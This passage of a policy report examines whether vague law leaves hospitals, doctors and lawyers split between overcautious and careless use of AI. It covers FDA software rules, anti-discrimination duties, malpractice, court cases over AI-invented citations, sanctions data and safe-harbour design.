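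The FCA could learn more by comparing the firms its supervisors faulted with the firms that told it their pilots had stalled. If the two groups barely overlap, that would lend some support to the idea that vague law makes some firms timid and others careless. If the same banks appear in both, it would be more useful to ask why one part of a bank can't get a chatbot approved while another runs a model that nobody has checked.

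## Has unclear regulation split hospitals and doctors?

American hospitals face a wider mix of laws than British banks, from fairly exact tests to very loose ones. Suppose a hospital wants two AI tools, one that warns staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Three bodies of law could apply: federal law on medical devices, a federal ban on discrimination, and state malpractice law, under which patients sue over negligent care.

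### Which software is a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that helps clinicians make decisions if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with many examples.

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
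- It works from medical information, such as a lab result or a published guideline.
- It gives a health professional recommendations and does not replace their judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Parts of the FDA's policy are close to a clear rule. The FDA does not regulate software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from a patient's diagnosis, age and preferences, but if the software also reads the patient's PET scans, it is a medical device. A developer can quickly tell which case applies, and can avoid regulation by leaving out the scans, even if they would make the plans better.

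Other parts are much looser. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". Critics of the 2022 guidance had argued that it added conditions not in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the new version as more lenient on single recommendations but otherwise taking the same approach.

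The FDA's clarification still leaves room for confusion about the sepsis tool. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA no longer considers how urgent a decision is when it asks whether software only supports a recommendation. But urgency still matters in the examples. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid enforcement, while software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Sepsis warnings usually concern the next few hours, so the sepsis tool is probably a device, though a developer who had read only about the relaxed rule might think otherwise.

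The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January without asking for public comment, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The guidance never mentions AI, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a measure to promote AI. The FDA replaced it with another version on 29 January. Neither version is binding, and software that benefits from the FDA's leniency may still legally be a device, so its developer can be fairly sure how the FDA will treat it but much less sure of its legal status.

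Generative AI is further behind. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of devices that use generative AI and monitor them after sale. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers sent hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The agency aims to draft its advice within the 12 months from October, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. (Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox for AI devices called the AI Airlock.)

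All this falls mainly on developers, but some hospitals develop their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build and use, so that it is regulated, but not like commercial products. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the idea.

### "Reasonable efforts"

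The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) imposes the duty that most resembles the FCA's wording. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health care, and a 2024 regulation applies the ban to any tool that supports clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) explains that a hospital must make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Most tools that predict illness use age, so the duty covers a great many tools.

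Hospitals asked what steps would satisfy the rule, but the department's Office for Civil Rights declined to require any in particular. It judges each complaint separately and may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. Hospitals can infer that having a committee to evaluate tools is better than having none, but not whether a committee that files the supplier's paperwork and never tests anything is enough. Because size and resources may count, a small rural hospital may lawfully do less than a university hospital, so the regulator intended some of the difference between them.

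The duty still applies. A federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest, which includes the section on decision-support tools, remains in force. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described HHS's intentions on enforcement that year as "less clear", after HHS had removed several compliance resources from the internet and reorganised itself.

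The duty became vaguer in July 2026, although its wording didn't change. HHS ended "disparate impact" liability under Title VI, the main civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes, leaving liability only for intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change applies only to Title VI, but Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from that law. If the sepsis tool misses more cases among Black patients without anyone intending it, a hospital can't be sure whether the regulator would still call that discrimination.

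The change also makes testing for bias less attractive. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, so a hospital that tests its tool and finds a gap has created a record that someone could use against it. Not testing avoids creating that record, although the hospital remains responsible for what it should have known. Together with doubtful enforcement, this is close to the situation in which the economic model predicts that a firm will take too much risk.

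### Following or ignoring the machine

Malpractice law is mostly state law, and judges and juries apply it case by case. A doctor is liable if their care falls below what competent doctors would provide in the same circumstances and this harms the patient. Courts have traditionally looked to what other doctors customarily do, which is little help with a tool that few doctors have used for long. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a summary of malpractice law that gives less weight to custom and more to medical evidence. For AI, courts may then face the open question of what the evidence supports instead of the open question of what is customary.

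Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that a doctor who gives standard care is unlikely to be liable even if an AI system correctly recommended something else, while one who departs from standard care on the system's wrong advice may well be. The safest course for doctors is therefore to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which means losing its benefit when it could improve on their own judgment. They also expected the standard of care to change, so that ignoring a good system might one day be negligent.

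In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient was then harmed. The system recommended either standard or unusual treatment. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's liability in participants' judgment, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. So a doctor who overrules an unconventional recommendation to be safe may be less protected than the legal analysis suggests, if real juries judge as the participants did.

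### Defensive medicine

Overcaution is easier to measure in medicine than in banking, because researchers have studied doctors' fear of lawsuits for decades. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors. Of these, 93% reported practising defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding complicated patients.

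Doctors have an interest in blaming lawyers, so spending records are better evidence than doctors' own accounts. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan compared states before and after reforms that directly reduced liability. Hospital spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied the American military, because active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue for negligent care. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity cut spending on hospital stays by about 5%, again without measurable harm to patients.

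These are measured cases of care whose cost exceeded its benefit, under one of the vaguest standards in American law. But they don't isolate the effect of that vagueness, because the reforms reduced what doctors stood to lose and left the standard as vague as before. The studies therefore measure fear of liability.

It is also hard to tell whether defensive medicine would lead doctors to use AI more or less. A radiologist who fears missing a tumour might run an AI system over every scan as a precaution, while another might refuse to use one because it would leave a record of every warning they overruled. A survey of adoption would count the first as keen on AI and the second as slow to adopt it, even though both are acting defensively.

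### When the law changes

The study of first devices that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite is Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The first firm in a category spent a third longer in the approval process, an extra 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay of that length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they were related to whether the FDA had published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to be the first in a category.

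On this evidence, a small company with a good generative device has reason to let another company go first while the FDA drafts its guidance. Stern did not study whether this delay encourages careless use, but it could, because a doctor who can't get an approved tool can still open a general chatbot.

For doctors, the closest evidence is Michael Frakes's *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013). Some American states switched from judging doctors by the customs of their own area to judging them by a national standard. After the switch, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. For example, if 30% of a state's patients had an operation that 20% had nationally, the state's rate would fall to between 25% and 27%.

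That is a large effect for a change in legal wording, and it narrowed differences in practice, the kind of split at issue here. However, national custom is no clearer than local custom. The law changed which colleagues doctors were compared with, and doctors adjusted their practice to match. Frakes also found no evidence that patients' health changed as practice converged, so much of the earlier difference may have been harmless. The lesson for AI is that doctors respond to the content of the standard, and that a shared benchmark, even a loose one, can make their practice more alike. It won't help much while hardly anyone has settled habits of using AI for others to copy.

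### Who tests their models

Hospitals adopted predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission, well before generative AI. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used them in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

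Local testing matters because a model that works in one place may not work in another. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that a government model for predicting readmissions performed poorly in Maryland and Florida. Retraining it on local data made it more accurate and less biased between patient groups.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed answers from 2,174 hospitals a year after Nong's survey. By then 31.5% used generative AI built into their electronic records system, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Hospitals also answered questions about checking predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitoring them after launch. The table covers only hospitals that used predictive models.

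| Kinds of checking applied to most or all predictive models | Share of these hospitals | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The second column appears to show a split, with four-fifths of hospitals having either all three habits or none. If the habits were unrelated, only about 8% of hospitals would have had none and 19% all three.

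The rest of the table supplies candidates for both kinds of error. About 9% of these hospitals did none of the checks consistently and were already using generative AI. Another 9% did all three and had no plans for generative AI within the year. The hospitals in the first group look careless, and the second group had the skills to use the technology and stayed out. (Some of that second group may have looked at the products of 2024 and sensibly decided to wait.)

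Everson and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for other differences, hospitals that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely than those that did one to be already using generative AI rather than planning to use it. They suggest that some of these hospitals wanted more proof before starting. Waiting for that proof could reflect overcaution or good management.

The "reasonable efforts" duty, which is specific to these tools, can't have produced the gap between hospitals that check them and hospitals that don't. The survey ran from April to September 2024, and hospitals did not have to comply with the duty until May 2025. They were already subject to other vague law, including malpractice law and the general ban on discrimination. A wider gap in a later round of the survey would support the hypothesis.

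### The records vendor

A hospital's electronic records supplier predicts its use of generative AI better than almost anything else in the survey. Although all the hospitals were subject to the same federal law, 49% of customers of Epic, the market leader, already used generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle's customers and 3% of CPSI/Evident's. Epic's customers made up about four-fifths of all the hospitals using it.

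Adjusting for size, finances and experience with predictive models narrowed the difference, but Epic's customers were still 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to be using generative AI or planning to within a year. The apparent lead of large hospitals over small ones disappeared after the same adjustment. Hospitals with the highest operating margins were 5 points more likely to be using or planning it, and those with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were 5 points less likely.

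Fear of the law doesn't seem to explain why many hospitals held back on generative AI either. Nearly half of those that held back used no predictive models of any kind, so they had probably fallen behind in technology generally. Hospitals in a larger system were more than twice as likely as independent ones to have generative AI already, perhaps because one head office signs the contract and pays the lawyers. An advantage from sharing legal costs would be an effect of vague law, since working out what "reasonable efforts" means costs about the same for one hospital as for thirty. The survey can't separate that effect from the effect of the software's price.

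It also can't rule out an effect of law on vendors. If Epic's lawyers are confident about the FDA's boundary and a smaller company's aren't, the smaller company would leave out a feature because of legal doubt, and hospital staff might never know why.

### Do lightly regulated tools spread faster?

Note-taking tools are probably the least regulated clinical AI. A tool that only records what people said makes no recommendations, so it is unlikely to count as a medical device, or as a decision-support tool under the discrimination regulation. That regulation also leaves out tools for scheduling, staffing and automated medical coding, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. A note-taking tool that starts suggesting diagnoses could become subject to both device rules and the discrimination regulation.

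These tools have spread fast. Everson and colleagues think that note-taking, and perhaps software that drafts replies to patients, account for most of the generative AI in their survey. If so, about a third of hospitals had installed such tools within two years of ChatGPT's release. They also cite 2024 surveys in which 31% of family doctors used AI for clerical work and 21% of physicians used it for documentation.

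Light regulation is one explanation for the rapid adoption, but doctors dislike paperwork, and a tool that writes it for them would sell under almost any legal regime. Everson and colleagues attribute the speed to hopes of reducing burnout and seeing more patients, and to hospitals copying each other. Their data include no comparison that separates the effects of these motives from the effect of light regulation.

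It is even harder to tell whether hospitals test lightly regulated tools less, because the survey asked about testing only for predictive models. The best-known warning concerns Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals used without FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 stays at one university hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

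Regulation would not necessarily have caught this. In *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 521 FDA-authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 43%. Hospitals may also check authorised devices less carefully because they assume the FDA has already done so. So the claim that lightly regulated tools are the untested ones is plausible but unproven.

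### Chatbots and tired doctors

Hospital surveys tend to miss doctors' unapproved use of AI. Everson and colleagues counted only generative AI built into the records system, so their survey left out doctors who type a patient's symptoms into a public chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Blease and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 family doctors in Britain, and a fifth said they used generative AI tools in clinical practice. Some used them to write documents after appointments and others to suggest possible diagnoses. This use may not all be unapproved, since some practices may have allowed the tools, and the survey doesn't show whether the doctors thought the rules permitted it.

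Workload explains much of this. A doctor with forty notes to finish at nine in the evening will be tempted to use a chatbot whether the policy is vague or strict. A vague policy may make it easier to give in, as the yellow light did in the traffic game.

Hospitals differ in how much they use AI and how well they check it, but on the whole these differences follow their vendors, money and technical staff more closely than vagueness in the law. The argument for a legal cause is stronger for individual doctors, who face malpractice suits personally and demonstrably spend money to avoid them. Frakes's results also suggest that doctors change their practice when the legal standard changes. The effect would show in whether a doctor acts on a sepsis alert after the hospital has bought the software, and the adoption surveys do not record that.

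## Have unclear duties split lawyers?

Lawyers' mistakes with AI are easier to study than doctors', because many of them end up in front of a judge. A lawyer who relies too heavily on a chatbot may file a brief citing a case that doesn't exist. The opposing lawyers can't find the case, and the judge writes a public decision about the mistake. Lawyers who avoid AI out of fear leave much less evidence.

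### Five duties

American lawyers must follow their state's rules of professional conduct, which most states adapt from model rules by the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, which advises on how the model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion isn't binding, but state regulators and courts take the committee's views seriously.

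| Duty | What the committee told lawyers | What it left to their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand the tool's limits and check its output | How much checking is enough |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering their information into a tool that learns from its users | Which safeguards make a tool safe enough |
| Supervision | Set clear policies on AI and train staff | What the policies should allow |
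| Candour to the court | Check citations, and correct any false statement made to a judge | Almost nothing |
| Reasonable fees | Bill for hours worked, not for hours the tool saved | When a fixed fee has become too high |

Candour is the only one of the five duties that works much like a rule. Competence is closer to the FCA's "reasonable steps". The committee wrote that the right level of checking for generative AI (GAI) "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes that line in its advice to law firms.

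The committee did say, as an example, that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller batch and found the summaries accurate. It didn't say how big the batch should be. If a lawyer with 400 contracts tests the tool on 20, a tool that gets 14% of contracts wrong has about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in the test. It would then get around 50 of the other 380 wrong. One conscientious lawyer might think testing 20 contracts is enough, while another might read all 400.

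The committee also thought that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking. That advice could mislead lawyers, because leading AI legal research tools hallucinated, or made things up, 17% to 33% of the time in tests reported in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states whose regulators had issued their own advice by 2024. That advice differs between states. Florida's bar recommends informed consent before a lawyer discloses confidential information to an outside AI system. California's bar tells lawyers to keep confidential information out of tools without adequate security and to remove details that identify the client. A lawyer who uses a secure tool without the client's informed consent is therefore more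 likely to be following the state's advice in California than in Florida.

Solicitors and barristers in England and Wales have similar duties under their own codes. In June 2025 the High Court made one of these duties more precise, holding in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The court also told managing partners and heads of chambers (the barristers who lead shared offices) to take practical measures to ensure this, but left them to decide which ones.

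### Bans, permissions and certificates

The British law firm Hill Dickinson restricted staff access to general AI tools in early 2025. The BBC reported that the firm had counted more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT from its systems in a single week, and that much of this use broke its AI policy. The firm could be an example of either caution or unapproved use, depending on whether one looks at the restriction or at the logs from before it.

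Some companies also forbid their outside lawyers to use generative AI on their work without permission. That may be overcaution, or a sensible way to protect valuable secrets.

Judges began issuing their own orders on AI in 2023, when Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that a person had checked anything AI had drafted. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered a similar rule for its whole area but decided against it, according to Vaquill. One southern state has since changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* describes a growing number of standing orders that warn people without lawyers about AI. A Northwestern University study found that over 60%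 of federal judges use AI tools in their work, according to ComplexDiscovery.

A lawyer who appears in several courts may have to disclose AI use in one, certify the citations in another and do nothing special in a third. Avoiding AI is the simplest way to comply with all three, so the courts' orders could produce overcaution even though each is clear enough by itself.

Fees give some lawyers another reason to hold back. If AI cuts a ten-hour draft to two hours, a lawyer who charges $300 an hour can bill $600 instead of $3,000. Critics think the ABA committee got this wrong, and LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* says the opinion "misfires" on fees. A lawyer who avoids AI to protect billable hours would look overcautious in a survey without being afraid of the law.

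None of this has kept most lawyers away from AI. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by 2026 most legal professionals were using general-purpose AI tools, and 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Clio, which sells software to law firms, put adoption in 2025 at 93% of mid-sized firms and 71% of solo practitioners (Smart Legal AI, 2026).

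### Invented cases

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers replied by citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and when the judge asked for copies, they filed opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fakes instead of admitting the mistake. The lawyers had turned to ChatGPT because their limited research subscription made federal cases hard to find, according to the summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin.

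The passenger lost more than his lawyers did. Rodriguez points out that the appeals court for New York had never settled whether judges may pause the time limit on his claim. His lawyers therefore had a real argument, but they didn't make it credibly.

In *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a homeless man against Haringey council cited five cases that didn't exist. The High Court heard it together with a claim against a Qatari bank, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's research and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The judges thought the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but referred the lawyers to their regulators instead.

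Lawyers with far more support have made the same mistake since. In November 2026, two High Court judges called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case "unsatisfactory". The case apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). In New York, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US firms, sent a bankruptcy judge a three-page apology for fabricated citations. The firm already had an AI policy, two compulsory training modules and a written instruction to verify everything, according to The Small Firm Brief.

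### Who files them

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. American cases dominate, partly because American court records are easier to search.

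Most of the American filers of AI-tainted court documents had no lawyer, according to Pfefferkorn's October 2025 count in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Two later counts of the same database give similar proportions.

| Count | American cases | Lawyers | People without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | 274 | 42% | 58% |
| UNC Law Library, June 2026 | 1,058 | About 40% | About 60% |
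| Vaquill, October 2026 | 1,492 | 39% | 59% |

British figures are smaller and tilt even more towards people representing themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. The rest were mixed or unclear. In a narrower search of published judgments, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One involved a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge weep.

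Charlotin's database doesn't record the size of a lawyer's firm, so Pfefferkorn looked up the 129 firms and public offices behind the 114 cases involving lawyers. Half were solo practices, another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. Pfefferkorn doesn't give a rate per lawyer, and because small practices dominate the American profession, they would account for many of the cases even if their lawyers were no more careless than others.

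Together with Clio's figures, this looks a little like the split. Solo practitioners are the least likely to use AI (29% don't use it, compared with 7% of mid-sized firms), yet they account for half the firms in trouble over it. But they have the same duties as lawyers at larger firms. They lack a colleague to check their briefs and money for good research tools, and that would be enough to produce both results.

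### A clear duty

Legal uncertainty can't explain the invented cases in court filings. Lawyers didn't need guidance from an ethics committee to know that a brief must not cite a decision that doesn't exist. As Judge Castel wrote, "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The explanation is even weaker for people without lawyers, because a lawyer's professional duties don't apply to them.

Ignorance explains more than unclear duties do. Many of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's cases hadn't understood that AI tools could produce false results. That excuse is weaker now than it was in 2023. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a decision in which a judge wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers are very unlikely to have been ignorant of the risks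 after two training modules.

Overwork is probably the larger cause. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with too many cases, unreliable colleagues and health or family problems. A tool that writes a brief in minutes must be very appealing to them. They know they should check the citations but run out of time.

Rule 11 of the federal court rules clearly requires a lawyer to make a "reasonable inquiry" before filing, but judges disagree about when they may punish one who didn't. According to Rodriguez, when a judge acts without a request from the other side, most federal appeals courts ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have done the same. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct close to contempt of court, and the Second, which covers New York, requires bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a New York lawyer cited three fake cases that his client had sent him, believing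 that another lawyer had found them. The judge concluded that this was extreme carelessness at most and imposed no sanction.

Judges in the same court can also disagree. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit appeal in which the majority merely reminded a lawyer to be careful, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of wrong or invented citations.

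By a rough calculation, fines alone do little to encourage checking. Suppose a brief has 15 citations from a chatbot, and checking them would take two hours, worth $600. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that the free version of GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, the brief has a 64% chance of containing at least one fake. Of the 587 American lawyers' cases that Vaquill counted, only 158 carried a monetary penalty, with a median of $3,000. Even if the other side always noticed a fake, the expected penalty would be about $520 (0.64 × 158/587 × $3,000), which is less than the cost of checking.

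The true average is higher because a few awards are very large, such as in one Oregon case where the total reached $110,204. Lawyers also fear for their reputation and their licence. Still, the calculation is consistent with Rodriguez's argument that sanctions had failed to deter lawyers up to the end of 2025.

Judges also tend to be more lenient with lawyers who own up. Adam Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were markedly less common after a prompt admission. Coale's *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (2026) describes a lawyer whom the court fined $2,500 for filing invented citations and then giving evasive answers. Leniency is a good way to get lawyers to tell the truth, but it also reduces the likely penalty for a careless filing if the lawyer plans to apologise.

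### Did the sanctions work?

For a long time, unclear duties did not split lawyers. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* reported that the number of cases in which courts caught someone misusing generative AI had risen sevenfold that year. In the first quarter of 2026, American courts imposed more than $145,000 in penalties, according to The Small Firm Brief, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted over 220 federal cases.

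The numbers have since begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, but that figure will grow because new decisions take time to reach the database. The whole list has also grown more slowly. It went from 1,455 cases on 17 May to 2,184 on 10 October, about 35 a week, and then to 2,334 by 23 November, about 24 a week. This is only a rough check, because the pace depends partly on how hard Charlotin and his helpers search.

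Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. The Princeton result fits poorly with that explanation, because GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than some earlier models, though lawyers had newer models to choose from by the autumn of 2026. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a Fifth Circuit warning that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law. A judge can tell that a case is invented by searching for it, but has to read a real case to check a quotation attributed to it.

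If sanctions explained the fall, lawyers should have improved more than people representing themselves, who have less to fear. *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), for example, reports that New York judges have not imposed big fines on non-lawyers. Yet the lawyers' share of American cases fell only from 42% to 39% in a year. Those figures are running totals, so a recent change would take time to show up in them. Sorting the 2026 entries by quarter and type of filer could settle the question. For now the better guess is that something common to both groups, such as the tools, explains most of the fall.

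### Client data

Client data is a fairer test of the hypothesis because the duty there really is vague. Suppose an employment lawyer wants an AI tool to summarise 300 pages of a client's medical records. The supplier promises not to train its models on them. The lawyer has removed the client's name, but the records still show the employer, the job and the date of the injury. Opinion 512 doesn't settle whether uploading them is safe enough, and the advice in Florida and California recommends different precautions. The lawyer could ask a bar ethics committee for an opinion, and Utah has let new kinds of legal service provider operate on trial. Most lawyers, though, have to decide for themselves.

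Lawyers' public statements on such questions lean towards caution. The newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina cites a Reuters report that lawyers are giving cautious advice on whether clients can share confidential matters with a chatbot without losing privilege. Privilege protects communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in court. Bans and client restrictions also suggest caution. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this behaviour from people who face a moderately vague standard and have a lot to lose.

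Private behaviour may be different. Hill Dickinson's staff were visiting ChatGPT thousands of times a day, and most legal professionals use general-purpose tools. Some have their clients' consent or a secure business version, and some never enter client information. Nobody outside a firm can tell how many enter it without consent or a secure version. Shadow use leaves no public record, unlike an invented case, which an opponent can find in a public file.

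The lack of a database of confidentiality breaches therefore doesn't show that lawyers are careful with client data. Without one, the thousands of invented cases show where carelessness is easy to catch, but very little about whether vague duties cause it.

A law firm with offices in California and Florida could use its own logs to run a small version of the trial suggested for businesses. It would count the lawyers who never use AI on client documents and those who put those documents into AI tools without precautions, then see whether both groups shrink after it tells everyone exactly which tools and documents are acceptable.

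## Do safe harbours reduce the split?

The employment lawyer with 300 pages of medical records has to guess which precautions a bar committee would accept. A safe harbour would settle this in advance, for instance by protecting any lawyer who removes names, employers and dates and uses a tool whose supplier has promised in writing not to keep the data. A timid colleague who had never used AI on client files could then start, and a careless one would have an easy way to qualify for protection. Whether both would do so depends mainly on where lawmakers set the limit and how much money and effort it takes to qualify.

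### How strong the protection is

Suppose a law protected lenders whose staff read at least 20% of an AI system's conversations, and a customer sued over a repayment plan she could never have kept. With full immunity, her claim would fail at the start. With an affirmative defence, the case would go ahead, and the lender would win if it could prove from its logs that staff had read the required 20%. With a rebuttable presumption, the court would start by assuming the lender had been careful, but the customer could win by showing that staff had read the conversations and ignored obvious warnings.

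A safe harbour may also protect a firm from some challenges but not others. The FCA, for example, promises in its handbook not to take action over behaviour in line with its guidance, which gives British lenders something like a narrow safe harbour. But the FCA decides whether the behaviour qualifies, and customers can still complain to the financial ombudsman.

Legislators rarely know which checks on a chatbot work, so they tend to base a safe harbour's qualifying steps on a framework from a standards body or a professional society, whose members know more but often have a stake in which checks are required. The steps can be as exact as the 20%. If they call for a "reasonable" programme instead, a firm is still left with uncertainty, now about whether it qualifies.

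Lawmakers must also decide who checks that a firm has taken the safe harbour's steps, and when. An auditor could certify the lender before launch, or there could be no check until something goes wrong. If missing the steps counts against a firm, the safe harbour works much like a rule, since few firms will want to be outside it.

### The two lenders with a harbour

The economic model's example of two made-up lenders shows how much a safe harbour's limit matters. When the legal line is vague, the closely supervised lender chooses a risk level of 4.6 and the lightly supervised one chooses 6.45, while the best level is 5. A safe harbour would give full immunity to any lender whose risk is no higher than a limit, h.

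Inside the harbour a lender pays for none of the harm, so it goes up to the limit, h, and earns 20h − h². It will use the harbour only if it can't earn more outside, where the closely supervised lender can expect 63.6 and the lightly supervised one 72.0 (all in thousands of pounds).

| Harbour covers risk up to | Closely supervised lender | Lightly supervised lender | Gap | Benefit minus harm, both lenders (£000) |
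|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harbour | 4.6 | 6.45 | 1.85 | 95 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.45 | 2.45 | 94 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 84 |

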